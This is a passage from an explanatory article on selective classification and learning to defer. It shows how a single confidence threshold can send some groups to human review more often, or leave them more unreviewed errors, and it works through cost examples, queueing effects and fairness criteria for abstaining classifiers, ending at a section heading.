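# Unequal deferral rates and who carries the cost of AI caution

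## How AI systems hand cases to people, and two ways a group can lose

Many organisations use a computer model to decide routine cases and leave the rest to people. A bank approves most loan applications automatically and sends some to a loan officer; a social media platform removes some posts automatically and queues others for moderators. Passing a case to a human decision-maker is called deferral. Giving no answer, whether or not a person then takes the case, is called abstention. In the 1950s, the engineer C. K. Chow was working out when a machine that reads printed characters should reject one instead of identifying it.

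The rule that picks cases for human review is usually the same for everyone, but it can still send one group to review far more often than another, or leave one group with more of the machine's mistakes.

### From a photograph to a decision

Suppose a clinic photographs a mole and feeds the picture to a model trained to tell malignant lesions from harmless ones. The model outputs a probability of malignancy, say 4%. It therefore predicts the likelier answer, "harmless", with 96% confidence. The system compares this confidence with a confidence threshold that somebody chose beforehand. If the threshold is 90%, the system clears the mole and no doctor looks at it. A mole with a 35% probability of malignancy is also predicted to be harmless, but with only 65% confidence, so it goes to a dermatologist. With this threshold, every case with a probability of malignancy between 10% and 90% goes to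 a person.

Two measures describe what such a rule does to a group, and Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, give them in a form that carries over directly. Write c for the confidence, t for the threshold and g for the group:

- deferral rate = P(c < t, given g), the share of the group's cases that the system does not decide itself;
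- selective accuracy = P(prediction correct, given c ≥ t and g), the accuracy on only those cases that it does decide.

A confident error is a wrong decision made with confidence above the threshold, so that no person is asked to review it.

In *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) tested several models on 5,920 skin-lesion images. The best-calibrated model got 7.4% wrong when it decided every case. When they withheld the most uncertain fifth, the error rate on the rest fell to 2.5%. At those rates, the model would get 74 of 1,000 patients wrong if it decided every case. If it instead deferred the 200 most uncertain cases to a doctor, those would include 54 of the 74 errors. The other 146 patients would wait for a doctor even though the model had been right about them, and 20 patients would get a wrong answer that nobody checks. No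 clinician reviewed the withheld images, so we don't know how many of the 54 errors a doctor would have corrected.

Those last 20 are not just bad luck. Uncertainty in the study rose with the number of models that got an image wrong, then dipped on the images that nearly all of them got wrong. A stricter threshold does little about such cases, because the model's confidence in them is high. Koole and colleagues also noticed that the harmless lesions with the lowest uncertainty almost all carried a measurement marker. The models seem to treat the marker as a sign of harmlessness, which is backwards, since a clinician places one when a lesion looks worth measuring. (They report this as an observation and did not quantify it.)

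Deferring cases this way depends on the system's confidence being calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. In an example from O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, roughly 70% of the items given a 70% chance of being positive should turn out positive. Calibration can hold overall and fail within a group. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with 95% confidence and gets 950 right, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. If 900 of those predictions are about people in a majority group, with 864 right, and 100 are about people in a minority, with 86 right, the model is right 96% of the time for the majority and 86% for the minority. A rule that sends cases to a person when confidence is below 90% would send none of these, although the model is right about the minority less than 90% of the time. If the model's confidence is too low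 for a group instead, members of that group are sent to review unnecessarily. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, a legal analysis of such rules in the United Kingdom, assume this same mixture of good overall and poor within-group calibration, and they note that developers rarely check even overall calibration.

### Rules that look beyond the model's confidence

A fixed confidence threshold takes no account of who receives the case. In effect, it assigns the same loss to every deferral and defers whenever the model's expected loss is higher. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed replacing that fixed loss with the human's expected loss on each case, so that the system defers when the person is likely to do better than the model. They call this learning to defer, and prove that it is equivalent to a fixed threshold if the human's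 loss is the same on every case, which it hardly ever is in practice.

In their example, again a skin cancer, a model does badly on melanomas without pigment, so a plain threshold sends these to the doctor. If the doctor does even worse on them, the model should decide despite its low confidence. The same reasoning applies to groups of people. If the human decisions are biased against a group, a less biased model should probably defer that group's cases less often. But this requires knowing how good the humans are, case by case. Madras and colleagues had trouble getting real decision data and simulated their decision-makers.

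A learned rule that takes the human into account does not by itself even out deferral rates. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) compared a plain confidence rule with two learned rules for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. With each rule set to defer about 10% of cases, the plain rule deferred 48.3% of the rarer class, and the learned rules deferred 46% and 38.1%. These classes are diagnoses, not demographic groups, but the result shows that the deferral rate for a small part of the population can differ greatly from the overall rate.

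Another family of rules uses prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. To build them, engineers take a batch of cases with known answers, record the model's score for each true answer, and find the cut-off that would have kept the true answer in 90% of the cases. For a new mole, the list holds every answer whose score clears the cut-off. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, describe how a system acts on the list. If the list holds only the harmless answer, the system releases the patient without review. If it holds only the dangerous answer, the system flags the patient for urgent attention, and if it holds both or neither, the system defers. Li, Liu and colleagues count flags as human review too, since a flag also takes up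 a clinician's time. When there are many possible answers, the length of the list can determine which cases to defer. *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) suggests handing the cases with the longest lists to an expert.

Set coverage is how often the lists contain the true answer. A system can have good set coverage and still decide very few cases, because a list of every possible answer always contains the true one. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), set coverage was close to the intended 90%, but 72.7% of the lists contained both "preterm" and "not preterm".

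### Too much review, or too little

*Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) states that a good triage rule should be right on the cases it keeps and escalate the ones it would otherwise get wrong, without wasting human effort on the rest. A rule can meet both requirements on average but fail either one for a particular group.

Over-deferral harms a group when the system sends its members to human reviewers more often than it sends other people, so they bear more of the delay, expense and repeated checks. O'Neill and Costello expect this to affect minorities in particular, because models have less data on small groups and so tend to be less confident about them. In a loan example from Sargeant and colleagues, applicants whom the model scores with low confidence go to manual review, where they wait longer and depend on which loan officer they get. Equally creditworthy applicants from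 well-documented groups get quick, consistent answers.

A group can also lose from too little deferral, which leaves it with confident errors. Jones and colleagues examined five datasets and found disproportionately many of these errors in the worst-served groups. One such group was patients with fluid around the lung but no chest tube or other support device. The tube is the usual treatment, so a model that relies on seeing one can miss the patients nobody has treated yet. A person kept waiting by over-deferral can notice the delay, but a patient whom the system wrongly clears has no reason to complain, at least for a while.

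The same group can lose in both ways. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 patients each. In group A, the system defers 100 cases and gets 18 of the other 900 wrong. In group B, it defers 300 and gets 56 of the other 700 wrong. Group B waits more and also receives more unreviewed mistakes, with a selective accuracy of 92% compared with 98% for group A. This can happen because the deferral rate counts cases inside the uncertain band, confident errors fall outside it, and a model can do badly in both places.

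Li and colleagues' audit reports something close to this in real data. They applied a prediction-set rule to 123 lung cancer patients, 28 of whom died within two years. At first the rule sent every patient to review. After a standard correction for the lower death rate in this cohort, it sent only 42.5%, and set coverage barely changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the corrected rule released 39% of the patients who died. It sent the other 61% to review, well above the overall rate of 42.5%. So the patients who died were over-represented in the review queue and also accounted for all the wrongful releases. The second result is partly a matter of definition, since only a patient who dies can be wrongly released. With only 28 deaths, the figures also vary widely from one random split of the data to another.

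The arithmetic behind the 39% matters for any minority. If the sets may miss the truth in 10% of all cases, all of those misses could fall on the same group. For a group that makes up a share s of the cases, the sets are only guaranteed to contain the truth in a fraction 1 − 0.10/s of that group's cases. This is 56.1% for a group with 22.8% of the cases, and zero for a group with 10% or less.

Li and colleagues also tried calibrating separately for the patients who died. Wrongful releases fell to 1.7% of those patients, but the share of all patients sent to review rose to 95.6%. A separate 90% cut-off needs at least nine known examples from the class, and a typical calibration batch held only about seven. Until it collects more data, a hospital with so few examples will probably have to choose between unreviewed errors and review for nearly everyone.

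### Who pays

For the person being judged, deferral means waiting and extra appointments, while a confident error can mean a missed cancer or a refused loan. Some errors hurt that person only later. Someone who gets a loan they cannot repay is pleased at first, but they and the lender eventually share the loss.

Deferral also burdens reviewers, who receive the harder cases, often with no help from the model. The handover itself can affect their work. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), clinicians missed needed treatment 42% of the time when told that the model had deferred to them, compared with 31% when no AI was involved.

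*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes the cost of a review and the human expert's error rate in the deferral rule and derives break-even points. If every wrong decision costs the same amount L, deferral is worthwhile when the model's chance of error times L exceeds the cost of the review plus the human's chance of error times L. The review cost covers what the institution pays, but not the patient's three weeks of waiting unless someone adds a term for them.

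*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. At that ratio, each deferred post delays others, so the paper proposes sending a post to a person only if the expected harm of leaving it to the machine outweighs the congestion it would add, which is estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. This is sensible for the platform as a whole, but it makes a post's chance of reaching a human depend on how many similar posts are ahead of it. That could matter a good deal to a group whose posts the model often can't classify with confidence.

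### When more review is a benefit

Deferral is often better for people than an automated decision. Sargeant and colleagues criticize abstention rules but say they do not regard deferral for human review as undesirable in itself; law and institutions treat human involvement as a safeguard. One skin cancer system in the NHS, Britain's public health service, gives patients with black and brown skin extra review on purpose. If the doctor is much better than the model at judging a group's moles, the members of that group who get the quick automated answer are worse off.

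The same deferral rate can therefore look fair or unfair depending on what happens after the handover. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next maths question correctly and that would leave uncertain predictions to a teacher. With 20% of predictions deferred overall, the rate was 15–18% for pupils in Years 5 to 8 and 22–29% in Years 9 to 11. They do not call this gap unfair, because they think it probably reflects the harder questions older pupils get, but they did not test this. The weakest quarter of pupils had the lowest rate, 16–17%, which Mitton and colleagues count in the system's favour because it does not push struggling children onto teachers by default. But if a teacher's attention is a benefit, the children who probably need it most get the least. This may be partly because the models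 tended to predict failure on hard questions with high confidence.

A low deferral rate can also mislead anyone who sees deferral purely as a burden, because it looks like favourable treatment. In Koole and colleagues' images, the model's uncertainty was lower for darker skin types than for lighter ones, so a common threshold would have sent cases on darker skin to a doctor less often. The test set held practically no malignant lesions on the darkest skin type, and only three to six on the two types next to it. The low uncertainty therefore mostly reflects a collection of harmless moles, and it doesn't show how often the model would confidently clear a melanoma on dark skin.

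## Why one confidence threshold treats groups differently

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) prove in *The Margin Knows the Background* that deferral rates match across groups at every possible threshold if and only if the model's confidence is statistically independent of group membership, meaning it has the same distribution in every group. With c, t and g as before, P(c < t, given g) must equal P(c < t) for every t and every g. Rates can still coincide at one threshold by chance, and groups with equal deferral rates can still differ a lot in selective accuracy.

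A model's confidence is unlikely to be independent of group, because it depends on how many similar cases the model learned from, how good the records were and how hard the case is, and all of these tend to vary between groups.

### Where uneven uncertainty comes from, and when more data helps

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a group's expected error into parts that add up:

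error of group g = noise + bias + variance

Variance is the error that comes from training on one sample rather than another. Bias is the error that remains on average over many samples because the model is too simple or fits the group poorly. The term doesn't refer to prejudice here. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same information. Each group's error is the sum of these three parts, so an engineer can ask which part produces the gap between two groups.

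A group with few training examples mostly has a variance problem, which more examples fix. Chen and colleagues found that a group's error usually follows a curve of the form αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of training examples from the group and δ is a floor that more data can't lower. Suppose α is 2, β is 0.5 and the floor is 5% for everyone. A majority with 10,000 records has an error rate of 7%, and a minority with 400 records has 15%. Collecting 9,600 more minority records closes the gap. But if the minority's floor is 12%, the same additional records only lower its error rate from 22% to 14%. Chen and colleagues warn that the floor is hard to estimate from small samples, so a hospital with 400 minority records may not be able to tell whether more data would close the gap.

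O'Neill and Costello propose avoiding the extra deferrals caused by scarce data by making predictions for small subgroups that are consistent with the larger groups they belong to. Their system abstains only where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction, so it does not penalise a subgroup just for being small.

Noisier records and harder cases both contribute to the noise term, and collecting more records of the same kind reduces neither problem. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can be expected to close the gap without new information, unless it is made worse than the best achievable model. When labels are unreliable, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) recommend labelling the same cases again, in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* When the cases themselves are hard, the remedy is to measure something new, if anything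 useful can be measured. Chen and colleagues suggest finding clusters of people where the gap is largest and collecting extra variables for them. In their intensive-care data, the accuracy of mortality predictions for cancer patients varied by as much as 20% between groups.

A human reviewer may be able to resolve uncertainty that a model cannot. In Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation, the machine is given only a post's type. Even with unlimited data, it could learn only how harmful posts of that type are on average, not which individual posts are harmful. A moderator can read the post itself. Deferral is most useful when the reviewer has extra information like this. If the reviewer has only the same limited information as the machine, the person being judged may wait and gain little.

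Misleading cues are a different problem because they can make a model confident when it should not be. Sahoo and colleagues tested three image models on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. They measured confidence as the difference between the scores of the two possible answers, and set a threshold meant to let the models decide 80% of the images. In the group decided least often, the share of images decided was 13.3, 22.0 and 15.6 percentage points below the overall rate for the three models. To check that the backgrounds were responsible, they made 23,176 composite pictures that put different scenery behind the same birds. Switching between land and water changed confidence 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another background of the same type.

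The largest gap, 22 points, came from a model trained on LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion captioned images, so a large amount of data doesn't by itself remove a cue like this. More examples that break the association, such as waterbirds photographed on land, would probably help.

Measuring confidence in another way can also narrow the gap, but not reliably. When Sahoo and colleagues used only the score of the likeliest answer, the gaps on Waterbirds shrank to between 4.0 and 6.2 points, but the overall error rate on decided images rose by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second collection of images, the same change raised the error rate in the worst-served setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points. For one model there, it did no better than mixing random numbers into the confidence score. Deferring people entirely at random would equalize deferral rates but have no other benefit. The groups in these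 tests are photographic backgrounds, and Sahoo and colleagues caution against treating the results as evidence about people.

The remaining cause is miscalibration within groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) measured how far one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy in groups defined by race and education. The excess ranged from 1.7 to 11.6 percentage points and was largest for Hispanic respondents with a college education. In nine of the groups, average confidence stayed between 56.0% and 58.2% while accuracy ranged from 48.2% to 54.8%. A confidence threshold can do little to account for these differences in accuracy, because the model is about equally confident in all nine groups.

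An overall check can miss the problem. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used synthetic data to audit a score that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care. They found no detectable overall error, but the score predicted too little illness among the sickest patients and too much elsewhere. Black patients made up a disproportionate share of the sickest group, and there was also a gap between Black and white patients within that group. The researchers separate these two findings because they call for different responses. The first is an error that affects everyone who is very sick, while the second means the model treats similarly sick people differently.

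The usual kind of recalibration changes little because it rescales all confidence scores with one rising curve, which leaves their order the same. A clinic that defers the 20% of cases with the lowest scores will defer the same people after recalibration. Rabanser and Papernot found that recalibration helps much only when it uses more information about each case and so can reorder the scores.

With enough labelled cases from each group, recalibrating the groups separately can change how people rank by confidence. In the earlier example, a model was 95% confident about everyone but right about the minority only 86% of the time. Separate recalibration would lower its confidence for the minority to 86%, below the 90% threshold, so all 100 of them would go to review. All 100 would have to wait, but the 14 errors among them would no longer go unreviewed, which may well be a good exchange.

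Collecting data from a system already in use may also fail to reveal its errors. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns the right answer only when an expert reviews a case. If the system overestimates its accuracy on some kind of case early on, it stops deferring those cases and so stops receiving the answers that would correct the estimate. If the system makes many confident errors about a group, those errors could continue for a long time.

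### How abstaining more can widen the gap

Jones and colleagues show how these causes affect a group once a threshold is in place. Their main tool is the margin, which is the model's confidence counted as positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong. For a yes-or-no question where the model gives its answer probability p, they measure confidence as ½ log(p/(1 − p)), which starts at zero when both answers are equally likely. A threshold of 1 on this scale corresponds to a p of about 88%.

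At threshold t, a case with a margin of t or more is a correct decision. A case between −t and t goes to a person, and a case at −t or below is a confident error. If F(x) is the share of a group's margins at or below x, the deferral rate is F(t) − F(−t), and the selective accuracy is

A(t) = (1 − F(t)) / (1 − F(t) + F(−t)).

The numerator is the share of cases the model decides correctly, and the denominator adds the confident errors.

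Jones and colleagues trained standard models on five datasets, each with a known misleading cue, and grouped the people or items by correct answer and cue.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Smallest group in the training data | Worst-served group's accuracy as abstention rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 | Mixed |
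| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Support device | Fluid but no device: 5,467 of 112,100 | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments with a mention: 2,446 of 269,038 | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Sentences that follow, with negation: 1,521 of 206,175 | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets as the models abstained more, so the average alone would not have revealed the differences between groups. On CelebA, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as abstention rose, because the model was more likely to be wrong about these photographs when it was more confident. On MultiNLI every group gained, but not equally. When the model went from deciding every case to deciding half of them, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95%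 for the next. The threshold cut the worst-served group's error rate by less than a third and the next group's by more than three-quarters, and the accuracy gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

A group that starts behind might be expected to stay behind, so Jones and colleagues built a comparison that allows for the starting point. At each threshold, their group-agnostic reference makes as many correct and as many incorrect decisions as the real system, but picks them at random without regard to group. Write C(t) and I(t) for the shares of all cases that the system decides correctly and incorrectly, and add a subscript g for the same shares within a group. The reference's accuracy for group g is then

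Ã_g(t) = C_g(0)·C(t)/C(0) ÷ [C_g(0)·C(t)/C(0) + I_g(0)·I(t)/I(0)].

Nobody could run this reference as a real system, because it requires knowing the right answers in advance. It is still a modest standard because it gives a struggling group no special help, although it meets one of the fairness criteria for abstention. On all five datasets, the real systems did substantially worse than the reference for the worst-served group.

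Three of the paper's propositions help explain these results. Proposition 1 covers margin distributions that are symmetric and "left-log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of F curves downwards to the left of the mean. These include normal distributions and some with two humps. For all such distributions, A(t) rises steadily with t if A(0) ≥ ½ and falls steadily if A(0) < ½. A small increase in the threshold discards some right answers and some wrong ones, and accuracy rises when it discards a larger fraction of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining right ones. If f is the density of the margins, this condition is f(−t)/F(−t) ≥ f(t)/(1 − F(t)).

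Suppose a group's margins are normally distributed with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1. The model is right on about 30.9% of the group's cases when it decides all of them, but on only about 17.8% of the cases it keeps at a confidence threshold of 1. This is consistent with the CelebA result, where the worst-served group's accuracy was below 50% before any deferral.

Proposition 3 gives a condition that the worst-served group must meet to do at least as well as the reference at every threshold. It assumes that the model is right about each group more than half the time, and that some of the worst group's margins lie around zero. With w for the worst group and o for everyone else, the condition is

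f_o(0)/f_w(0) ≤ (1 − A_o(0)) / (1 − A_w(0)).

When the threshold first rises above zero, it has to remove at least as large a fraction of the worst group's errors as of everyone else's. This is difficult when the worst group starts with many errors. For example, two equally large groups might have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 2 for group A and 0.5 for group B. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 then removes 21% of A's errors but only 11% of B's.

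Proposition 4 covers this pair. If two distributions are log-concave, as normal distributions are, and one is the other shifted by a distance d, so that f_o(x) = f_w(x − d), then the worse group's selective accuracy A_w(t) is at most its accuracy under the reference, Ã_w(t), at every threshold. At threshold 1, group B has more of its cases deferred than under the reference (62% instead of 46%) and still has lower selective accuracy (82.2% instead of 88.2%). In the X-ray dataset, too, the worst group's margin distribution is roughly a shifted copy of the average.

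These results don't cover every distribution of margins. On Waterbirds and the X-rays, the worst group's margins have a long tail of confident errors, and its accuracy first rises and then falls as the threshold increases. Jones and colleagues leave open why this happens. A threshold can also favour the worst-served group, mainly when its margins vary less than other people's. In simulations with normally distributed margins, this happened under some settings, but the group did worse than the reference under most.

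Jones and colleagues then tried group-robust training, which minimises the worst group's loss instead of the average loss. Accuracy before any abstention and the margin distributions both became much more similar across groups. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as the model abstained more, at about the same rate as the reference, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. The method needs group labels during training, which many organisations don't have. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) also reports that the method "breaks abstention" on online comments.

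Jones and colleagues say they studied selective accuracy in isolation. They left the downsides of abstaining, and the fairness of deferring some groups more than others, to future work.

### The worst-off group depends on the price of waiting

A third group shows why that cost matters. Group C's margins have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so the model is often very confident about its members and often wrong. A threshold of 1 applies to everyone. To price the result, add up what happens to an average member of each group:

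cost = deferral rate × (wait + human error rate × harm) + confident errors × harm

Suppose a wrong decision does 10 units of harm and human reviewers get 10% of cases wrong. In the last two columns, a wait does 1 unit and 10 units of harm, respectively.

| Group | Deferred | Confident errors | Selective accuracy | Cost if a wait costs 1 | Cost if a wait costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (mean 2, sd 1) | 15.7% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.33 | 1.74 |
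| B (mean 0.5, sd 1) | 62.5% | 6.7% | 82.2% | 1.92 | 7.54 |
| C (mean 1, sd 3) | 24.8% | 25.2% | 66.4% | 3.02 | 5.25 |

C is worst off when a wait does less than about 3.9 units of harm, because of its confident errors. Above that level, B is worst off because most of its members wait. Someone who compared only deferral rates would always pick B as the disadvantaged group, or C if they compared only selective accuracy.

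How much harm a delay does, compared with a wrong decision, depends on the person's situation. For a tenant whose rent is due, a benefit payment that arrives a month late could be nearly as bad as a refusal, while a patient with a harmless mole is harmed much less by waiting than by a wrong decision.

The same threshold also corresponds to a different accuracy in each group. At a stated confidence of 88%, the model is right about 98% of the time for A, 73% for B and 56% for C. C therefore needs far more review than it gets. If a wait costs 1 unit, the threshold that minimizes C's cost would defer about 95% of its cases and lower that cost from 3.02 to 1.98. A would be slightly better off with no deferral, at a cost of 0.23.

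The ranking also depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they got 30% of B's deferred cases wrong instead of 10%, B's cost would be 3.17 even with short waits, and B would be worse off than C. The calculation uses the same reviewer error rate for every group, and an institution would have to check whether that holds.

### Scarce reviewers make the wait longer for everyone

The price of waiting isn't fixed, because the threshold itself affects how long people wait. Suppose each of the three groups sends in 40 cases a day. A threshold of 1 defers about 41 of the 120, and 25 of those come from group B. In the simplest model of a queue, where cases arrive at random and review times vary at random, the average time until a decision is

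1 / (cases reviewers can handle per day − cases deferred per day).

If the reviewers can handle 50 cases a day, the average wait is 0.11 days. If staff leave and capacity drops 16%, to 42 cases a day, the average wait is 1.2 days, almost eleven times as long. That increase is roughly the difference between the two cost columns in the table. B is now the worst-off group, even though the model, the threshold and the applicants haven't changed.

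A small change to the threshold can undo most of this. Lowering it from 1 to 0.9, or from about 88% to 86% stated confidence, reduces the deferred cases to about 37 a day and the average wait to 0.21 days. It also adds roughly one confident error a day across all 120 cases. Whether the shorter wait justifies the extra error depends on how the error affects someone, and an institution can't compare the two unless it measures waiting times.

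Many institutions have little reason to count it, since they pay for reviewers and often for errors, while the applicant does the waiting. If the wait counts as the cost of a review, the earlier break-even rule favours deferral when the model's chance of error exceeds the human error rate plus wait/harm. An institution that sets the cost of waiting to zero will defer anyone for whom the model's chance of error is above 10%. With a wait that costs 1 unit, the right cut-off is 20%. With a wait that costs 10, no case should go to review at all, and even group B would be better off with the machine's decisions, at a cost of 3.09 instead of 7.54. (A better response would usually be to hire reviewers.)

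A fixed threshold can also send too few posts to human moderators. Lykouris and Weng point out that the numbers of borderline posts and available moderators both fluctuate. On a quiet day, a fixed threshold leaves moderators idle while the machine makes mistakes they could have caught.

Saketos and colleagues work out the best rule for a queue like this. Like Lykouris and Weng's rule, it weighs a machine error against the delay that a deferral causes for others, but it also counts the cost of the review. The rule defers fewer cases as the queue grows. The total waiting time needed to clear a backlog rises faster than the backlog's length. When at most one case leaves the queue at a time, a backlog of eight causes 3.6 times as much total waiting as a backlog of four.

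They tested the idea with language models answering mathematics and medical exam questions. When reviewers could fall behind, rules that ignored the queue generally did much worse than rules that accounted for it. They did as well or nearly as well when every review finished before the next question arrived. The experts in this model are always right. Its costs are totals for the whole system, so a rule that minimises the total can still leave one group with most of the waiting, as the 25 daily cases from group B show.

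### Pupils' answers: equal by gender, unequal by age

A single confidence threshold doesn't always produce different deferral rates across groups. In Mitton and colleagues' study of pupils' maths answers, the deferral rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender in all three models tested. The test used 1,493 pupils whose answers the models had not seen in training. Deferral also picked out less reliable predictions, since those sent to a teacher were wrong about one and a half times as often as the rest.

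The same threshold deferred older pupils more often than younger ones. Mitton and colleagues attribute this to older pupils getting harder questions, but some of their other results don't fit that explanation well. Question difficulty alone accounted for at most 1.5% of the variation in the part of the uncertainty that comes from the model's limited knowledge, and total uncertainty was lower on harder questions.

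Harder material could still explain the difference between year groups, since the failure rate on a single question doesn't measure the difficulty of a whole curriculum. But a shortage of training data on older pupils would produce the same difference. Mitton and colleagues mention the option of setting a separate threshold for each year group, which would even out the deferral rates whatever the cause. More data from older pupils would improve the predictions only if a shortage of data is the problem.

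## Fairness criteria for abstention, and which of them conflict

The model could defer equally often for every year group and still be wrong more often about some pupils than others. Equal deferral is one of several fairness criteria for systems that abstain, and a system can meet one while failing another badly.

In the table, c, t and g are confidence, threshold and group, as before. Y is the true answer, Ŷ the model's answer, R the model's score (its stated probability of "yes") and S the prediction set.

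| Criterion | What must hold for the groups |
|---|---|
| Equal deferral rates | P(c < t, given g) is the same for every g |
| Equal selective accuracy | P(Ŷ = Y, given c ≥ t and g) is the same for every g |
| Sufficiency | P(Y = 1, given R = r and g) is the same for every g, at each score r |
| No rising error | The error of g on cases with c ≥ t never goes up as t goes up |
| No harm | The error of g on decided cases is at most its error when the model decides every case |
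| Equal set coverage | P(S contains Y, given g) is the same for every g |
| Equal set size | The average number of answers in S, given g, is the same for every g |
| Equal joint error rates | P(final decision is wrong, given Y = y and g) is the same for every g, for y = 0 and y = 1 |

### Equal waiting and equal accuracy

Equal deferral rates keep any group from doing more than its share of the waiting. The simplest way to get them is to set a separate threshold for each group. In the earlier example, a common threshold of 1 deferred 34.3% of all cases, most of them from group B. Deferring 34.3% of each group instead would require thresholds of about 1.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 1.4 for C. B's confident errors would then rise from 6.7% to 15.8% of its cases, and more of A's cases would go to review, although the model was almost always right about them. If a wrong decision does 10 units of harm,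 as in the earlier example, B gains from this change only if a wait does more than about 2.2.

Equal selective accuracy protects the people whose cases the machine decides. Raising C's selective accuracy to B's 82.2% would take a threshold of about 5.7 and defer 93% of C's cases. That threshold is close to the best one for C if a wait costs 1 unit, but if a wait costs 10, it roughly doubles C's cost, from 5.25 to 10.4.

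Selective accuracy also counts all errors alike. Suppose a model classifies 100 moles in each of two groups and gets five wrong in each. If one group's errors are all false alarms and the other's are all missed cancers, the criterion is satisfied even though the second group is far worse off. One remedy is to check each kind of answer separately. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) does this with COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, by measuring the fraction of predicted reoffenders who did not reoffend.

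### The same score should mean the same thing

Sufficiency requires that people with the same score, say 70%, turn out positive at the same rate in every group. It rules out the model described earlier that was 95% confident about everyone but right about the minority only 86% of the time. A score that satisfies sufficiency can always be rescaled to be calibrated within every group.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency*, prove that with such a calibrated score, raising the threshold increases selective accuracy in every group. This is because a higher threshold removes the least confident of the remaining cases, and if confidence is calibrated within each group, these are also the cases the model is most likely to get wrong. The fall in accuracy that Jones and colleagues saw for blond men in CelebA could not happen with a score like this.

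The groups can still end up with different accuracy. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, the threshold is 90%, and the model decides 100 cases in each. In one group, 50 cases have a confidence of 99% and 50 have 91%, so about 95 decisions are right. In the other, 10 have 99% and 90 have 91%, so about 92 are right. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) makes a related point about final decisions, which is that a single threshold typically can't make them satisfy any of the three standard criteria: sufficiency, equal rates of positive decisions, and equal error rates.

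A model can also satisfy sufficiency when it has very little information about a group. If a lender's model has only a minority group's overall repayment rate, 70%, it can give every member a score of 70%. Those scores are perfectly calibrated, but with a 90% threshold every member goes to manual review.

To push a model towards sufficiency, Lee and colleagues train it to minimize

prediction loss + λ · I(Y; group, given the model's features).

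The second term is the information a person's group adds about the answer beyond the model's internal features, and λ sets the term's weight. To estimate this information, the method trains a small classifier for each group on the shared features, then compares how well the classifier for a person's own group predicts the answer with how well one for a randomly drawn group does. If they predict it equally well, knowing the group adds no information beyond the features.

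They tested this on four datasets, measuring the gap between two groups in precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) across all deferral rates. On Adult, a US census dataset for predicting income, the gap fell from 0.220 to 0.021, but overall accuracy, also measured across all deferral rates, fell from 0.931 to 0.887. This was a hard test because they had removed all but 50 of the positive examples for one sex. On CelebA, CivilComments and the chest X-rays, the gap fell by 52% to 86% and overall accuracy rose. Group-robust training narrowed the gap on three of the datasets but widened it on the X-rays, from 0.064 to 0.080.

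These gains may not replicate. Peters, Crosbie and colleagues (2022) titled their replication attempt *[¬Re] Reproducing 'Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency'*, and the "¬", the logical symbol for "not", suggests that the attempt failed.

Sufficiency conflicts with some common criteria for ordinary classifiers. *Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (2024) explains that sufficiency and equal rates of positive predictions can't both hold when the groups have different base rates (shares of people who are truly positive). Suppose both criteria hold. Then in each group the same fraction r of people get a "yes", the same fraction a of those are truly positive, and the same fraction b of the people who get a "no" are truly positive. The base rate is therefore ar + b(1 − r) in both groups, so it can't differ. When base rates differ, sufficiency also conflicts with equal error rates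 under a mild extra condition.

### Who gains as the system abstains more

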